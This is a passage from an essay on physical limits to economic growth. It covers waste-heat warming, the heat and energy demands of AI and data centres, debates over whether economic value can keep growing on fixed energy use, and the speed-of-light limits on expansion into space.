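All these limits are ceilings on the size of the economy, assuming each unit of output keeps needing as much energy and land as it does now. A brake, by contrast, lowers the growth rate before the economy reaches its maximum size. Suppose growth starts at 30% a year and falls in proportion to the room left under a ceiling of 5,000 times today's output. The economy would still grow by 29% a year at 100 times today's size, and growth would fall to 15% only at 2,500 times today's size.

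Growth can slow long before it reaches these limits, so a distant limit doesn't show that growth towards it will be fast. Companies will put solar panels on sunny, empty land first, and later ones will have to go on farmland, on mountains or at sea, where they cost more. Solar power's energy payback time also limits the growth rate, however much sunlight is left.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it runs a lorry or a computer. The Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets warmer. If people release more heat, the Earth warms until it radiates the extra heat away.

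Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive a simple formula for the warming:

ΔT = T₀ · [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)·S))^(1/4) − 1]

Here T₀ is the Earth's present average surface temperature, 288 kelvin (15 °C), and Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the fraction of that sunlight the Earth reflects, about 0.3. For small amounts of waste heat, each extra watt per square metre warms the surface by about 0.3 °C.

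People now release about 0.04 watts of waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, enough to warm it by a hundredth of a degree. Greenhouse gases trap 2.7 watts per square metre. Waste heat is therefore a trivial problem today, but it would grow with energy use even if nobody burned fossil fuels.

The next table applies to energy from fuels, including nuclear fuel. The first row uses the formula, and the energy limits in the other two rows come from *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018).

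| Warming from waste heat | Energy use, compared with today | At 3% a year | At 30% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 90 times | 152 years | 17 years | 6.5 years |
| 7 °C | 630 times | 218 years | 25 years | 9 years |
| 12 °C | 1,160 times | 239 years | 27 years | 10 years |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that 12 °C of warming would make large parts of the Earth too hot for humans and most other mammals. A rapid rise of 6 °C might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity.

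The formula probably understates the warming, because it leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. When Balbi and Lingam tested it on the waste heat projected for the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gave 0.36 °C of warming, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. With enough heating, the feedbacks would run out of control and make the planet uninhabitable. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) cites climate models in which this happens once the Sun's heating rises by anywhere from 10% to more than 21%. Waste heat would have the same effect at roughly 650 to 1,400 times today's energy use.

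Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, combine waste heat with greenhouse warming and set a very generous limit of 7 °C of total warming. They find that an economy growing by 2% a year would reach this limit within a few centuries at best, even with fusion power. The researcher Carl Shulman expects a fast-growing machine economy to reach it much sooner, and considers waste heat the hardest of the Earth's limits to engineer around, according to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*.

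Solar power causes less warming than fuel because most of the light a panel absorbs would have heated the ground anyway. Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all of it adds to the heat the Earth already receives.

Suppose a square metre of pale desert receives an average of 250 watts of sunlight and reflects 75 of them. A black panel there absorbs all 250 watts and turns 50 into electricity, which also becomes heat once someone uses it. The panel adds 75 watts of heat, because it absorbs the light the desert would have reflected. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity would release 150 watts to supply the same 50. Per unit of electricity, today's panels on bright ground cause half as much warming as nuclear power. Panels that reached the 70% limit would cause a seventh as much as nuclear power, and any panel adds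 less heat on dark ground, which reflects little light.

Solar power is still partly subject to the heat limit. If panels captured all the sunlight that the Earth now reflects, the planet would warm by about 27 °C, according to Balbi and Lingam's formula. The Earth would therefore become too hot before people could use the full five-thousandfold supply.

### Two papers on AI and heat

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, argue that AI could raise the growth of electricity demand from 3% to 15% a year and so bring these limits within a lifetime. They calculate the time to each limit as

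t = k / r

where r is the growth rate and k depends mainly on the logarithm of the ratio between the limit and today's use. Waste heat would raise the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water at a k of about 10. That takes 333 years at 3% growth and 67 years at 15%. The oceans' deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, would last 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use. At 15% growth it would last 147 years.

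The arithmetic is right, but the 67-year figure depends on applying AI's growth rate to all the energy people use. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, AI accounted for 1.5% of electricity in 2024, and electricity is only part of the energy supply. Total supply grew by 1.7% in 2025, according to Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026).

Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, so a rate of 15% is not too high for them. If only their consumption grew by 15% a year, it would reach the boiling limit in about 106 years instead of 67, so starting from a much smaller base adds only about 39 years. It is more doubtful that 15% growth could last a century. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that might slow AI down, including expensive electricity, more efficient hardware and a shortage of training text, but their timelines include none of them.

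They also run a simulation in which energy use keeps growing until the deuterium runs out in 2200. The simulation leaves out the resulting warming, which would boil the oceans decades before then. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, and the paper presents solar power in space as the obvious next step.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, expect heat to become the main bottleneck for AI within decades. They write the world's total release of heat as

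E_total(x) = E_base − E_saved(x) + E_AI(x)

where x is the ratio of production that AI manages to production that people manage. At first, they argue, AI saves far more energy than it uses. For example, calculating better routes for the world's 40,000 large ships takes little electricity and could save a great deal of fuel. Later, an AI-run economy expands on its own and its energy use overtakes the savings.

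They sketch four paths for energy use. Without AI, it rises until it passes the Earth's limit. With AI, society could keep the energy savings and stay below today's level, use the saved energy for more computing and return to about today's level, or keep expanding until energy use is just under the limit.

The paper doesn't estimate when any of this would happen. Its turning points are illustrative, with expansion taking over at an x of 3 and heat passing the limit at an x of 10, and it gives no value for the limit itself. A planet that is 1 °C warmer radiates about 3.3 watts more per square metre, so the Earth's heat loss has no fixed maximum short of a runaway greenhouse, although Zhu and Zhu describe this outlet as nearly full.

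Data centres now release enough heat to warm the Earth by about 0.00003 °C. To warm it by 1 °C, they would have to use 30,000 times as much electricity, a level they would reach in 66 years at their 2025 growth rate. If electricity use at all data centres grew by 50% a year, as it did at AI-focused centres, they would reach that level in about 25 years. Data centres could therefore reach a heat limit within decades, but only if such rapid growth continued throughout.

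Energy savings would not keep the economy below these limits for long. If AI halved the energy needed for everything people do, an economy growing by 30% a year would be using as much energy as before in 2.6 years.

### Can value grow when energy use can't?

Energy use on Earth must level off eventually. Murphy argues in *Limits to economic growth* that economic growth would then have to end too, probably within a century.

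Murphy, a physicist, argues that efficiency can improve only so far. Electric motors already turn 80–90% of their energy into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. Once such gains run out, growth must come from activities that need few physical resources, such as counselling or art dealing. If half the economy depends on physical resources when their use stops growing, and total output keeps growing by 2.3% a year (tenfold a century), that half's share of the economy falls to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200.

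Food and energy would then cost almost nothing compared with people's incomes. Murphy finds this absurd because everyone needs them and the supply is limited, so somebody could buy the whole supply and raise the price. Murphy concludes that physical goods must take up some minimum share of income, and that growth stops when the economy reaches that minimum.

Murphy first tried the argument on an economist at a dinner. He wrote up the conversation from memory in *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (Resilience, 2012), and admits that his account favors the physicist. In it, the economist begins by saying that energy could become too cheap to worry about, and ends by accepting that its cost would not fall below some minimum share of output, perhaps 1%. In *Murphy on Growth Limits*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that energy use is bounded but disputes that this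 must stop economic growth.

Murphy's argument is weak where it relies on a minimum share for energy, because real output can grow while that share stays constant. Suppose people spend $1 on energy and $99 on everything else. Better ideas then double the amount or quality of everything else, while the energy supply stays the same and the price of energy doubles. People now spend $2 on energy and $198 on everything else, so energy still takes 1% of income, but real output has almost doubled. Murphy treats the higher energy price as inflation, but it is a change in the price of energy relative to other goods.

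This works as long as people can keep getting more value from the same energy. If energy is hard to replace, growth falls towards the rate at which people learn to use it better, as in the models with scarce land. So Murphy's conclusion could still be right about fast growth, although a minimum share doesn't establish it.

Abbot and Malani found that output per unit of energy rose by 1.2% a year from 1965 to 2020. If that continued, a constant population could keep getting richer by 1.2% a year without using any more energy. That is about 70% of the rate at which income per person grew over the same period. In the 75 years or so since the Statistical Review first appeared, the world economy has grown fourteenfold and energy use sixfold, according to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*. Output per unit of energy therefore also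 rose by a little over 1% a year over this longer period.

Murphy argues that efficiency gains must run out. Abbot and Malani reply, much as Stiglitz did to Daly, that applying physical limits to GDP is a "category error". For example, a new pill that prevents dementia would be worth an enormous amount and take almost no extra energy to make. But nobody knows whether people will keep discovering such pills at a steady rate.

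Abbot and Malani also built a model that assumes output will keep growing at its historical rate and calculates how much energy this would take. The amount depends almost entirely on how much harder each discovery makes the next one. With the median estimate across industries, the economy reaches the heat limit in less than 100 years. With values slightly more favourable than the historical estimates, it reaches the limit after more than a thousand years or never. The result is this sensitive because energy accounts for only about 2% of production in the model, so if technology falls 1% short, the economy needs roughly 65% more energy to make up the difference.

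They conclude that growth could last a millennium or more, but that this is very uncertain. They also concede that markets won't prevent overheating on their own, since nobody pays for releasing heat. A government would have to tax it.

After the dinner, Murphy conceded that life could keep improving on a fixed supply of energy, perhaps for thousands of years, and that this would count as a kind of growth, but doubted that it could continue at 2% a year. The remaining dispute is whether such growth would be 1% a year, somewhat more, or close to zero. None of these economists' replies supports explosive growth on a fixed energy supply.

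### Moving into space

The Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times as much light as reaches the Earth. Collectors orbiting the Sun could in principle capture all of it, which would allow another 31 doublings of energy use. These would take about 730 years at 3% growth and 82 years at 30%.

People would have to use most of this energy in space. Balbi and Lingam point out that power sent to Earth from panels or mirrors in orbit comes from sunlight that would otherwise have missed the planet, so it adds heat much as a fusion plant does.

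Getting rid of heat would be no great obstacle for a data centre in orbit that runs on sunlight, because its radiators would be much smaller than its solar panels. Zhu and Zhu note that a vacuum is a good insulator, with no air or water to carry heat away, so a large data centre in orbit would need radiators covering several square kilometres. A flat radiator at 60 °C that gives off heat from both sides needs about 0.7 square kilometres for each gigawatt, while solar panels that supply a gigawatt at 20% efficiency would cover 3.7 square kilometres.

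Beyond the Sun, the speed of light limits growth. If settlers spread out from the Earth in all directions at a constant speed, the distance they have covered is proportional to the time t since they left. The volume of space they occupy, and roughly the number of stars in it, is proportional to t³. Its growth rate is therefore

3 / t

which is about 3% a year after 100 years and 0.3% after 1,000. Faster ships would reach more stars, but the percentage growth rate would be the same. Once the settled region was wider than the thickness of the galaxy's disc, about 1,000 light years, the rate would fall towards 2/t. Exponential growth needs a constant percentage every year, so expansion into space can't sustain it.

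Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that energy use could grow by 15% a year only until the frontier of settlement was 20 light years away, when it would have to move at the speed of light to sustain that rate. At 1% growth, the distance would be 300 light years. Output could grow faster than territory for a while if settlers built up the places they had reached or found more valuable uses for the same energy.

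The speed of light would limit how fast energy use could grow without setting a fixed maximum, because the economy could keep expanding into space for a very long time. But it would end explosive growth in energy use early. If energy use grew by 30% a year from today's level, it would match the Sun's entire output in about 117 years. The economy would then need the output of a second star within 2.6 years, and the nearest one is more than four light years away.
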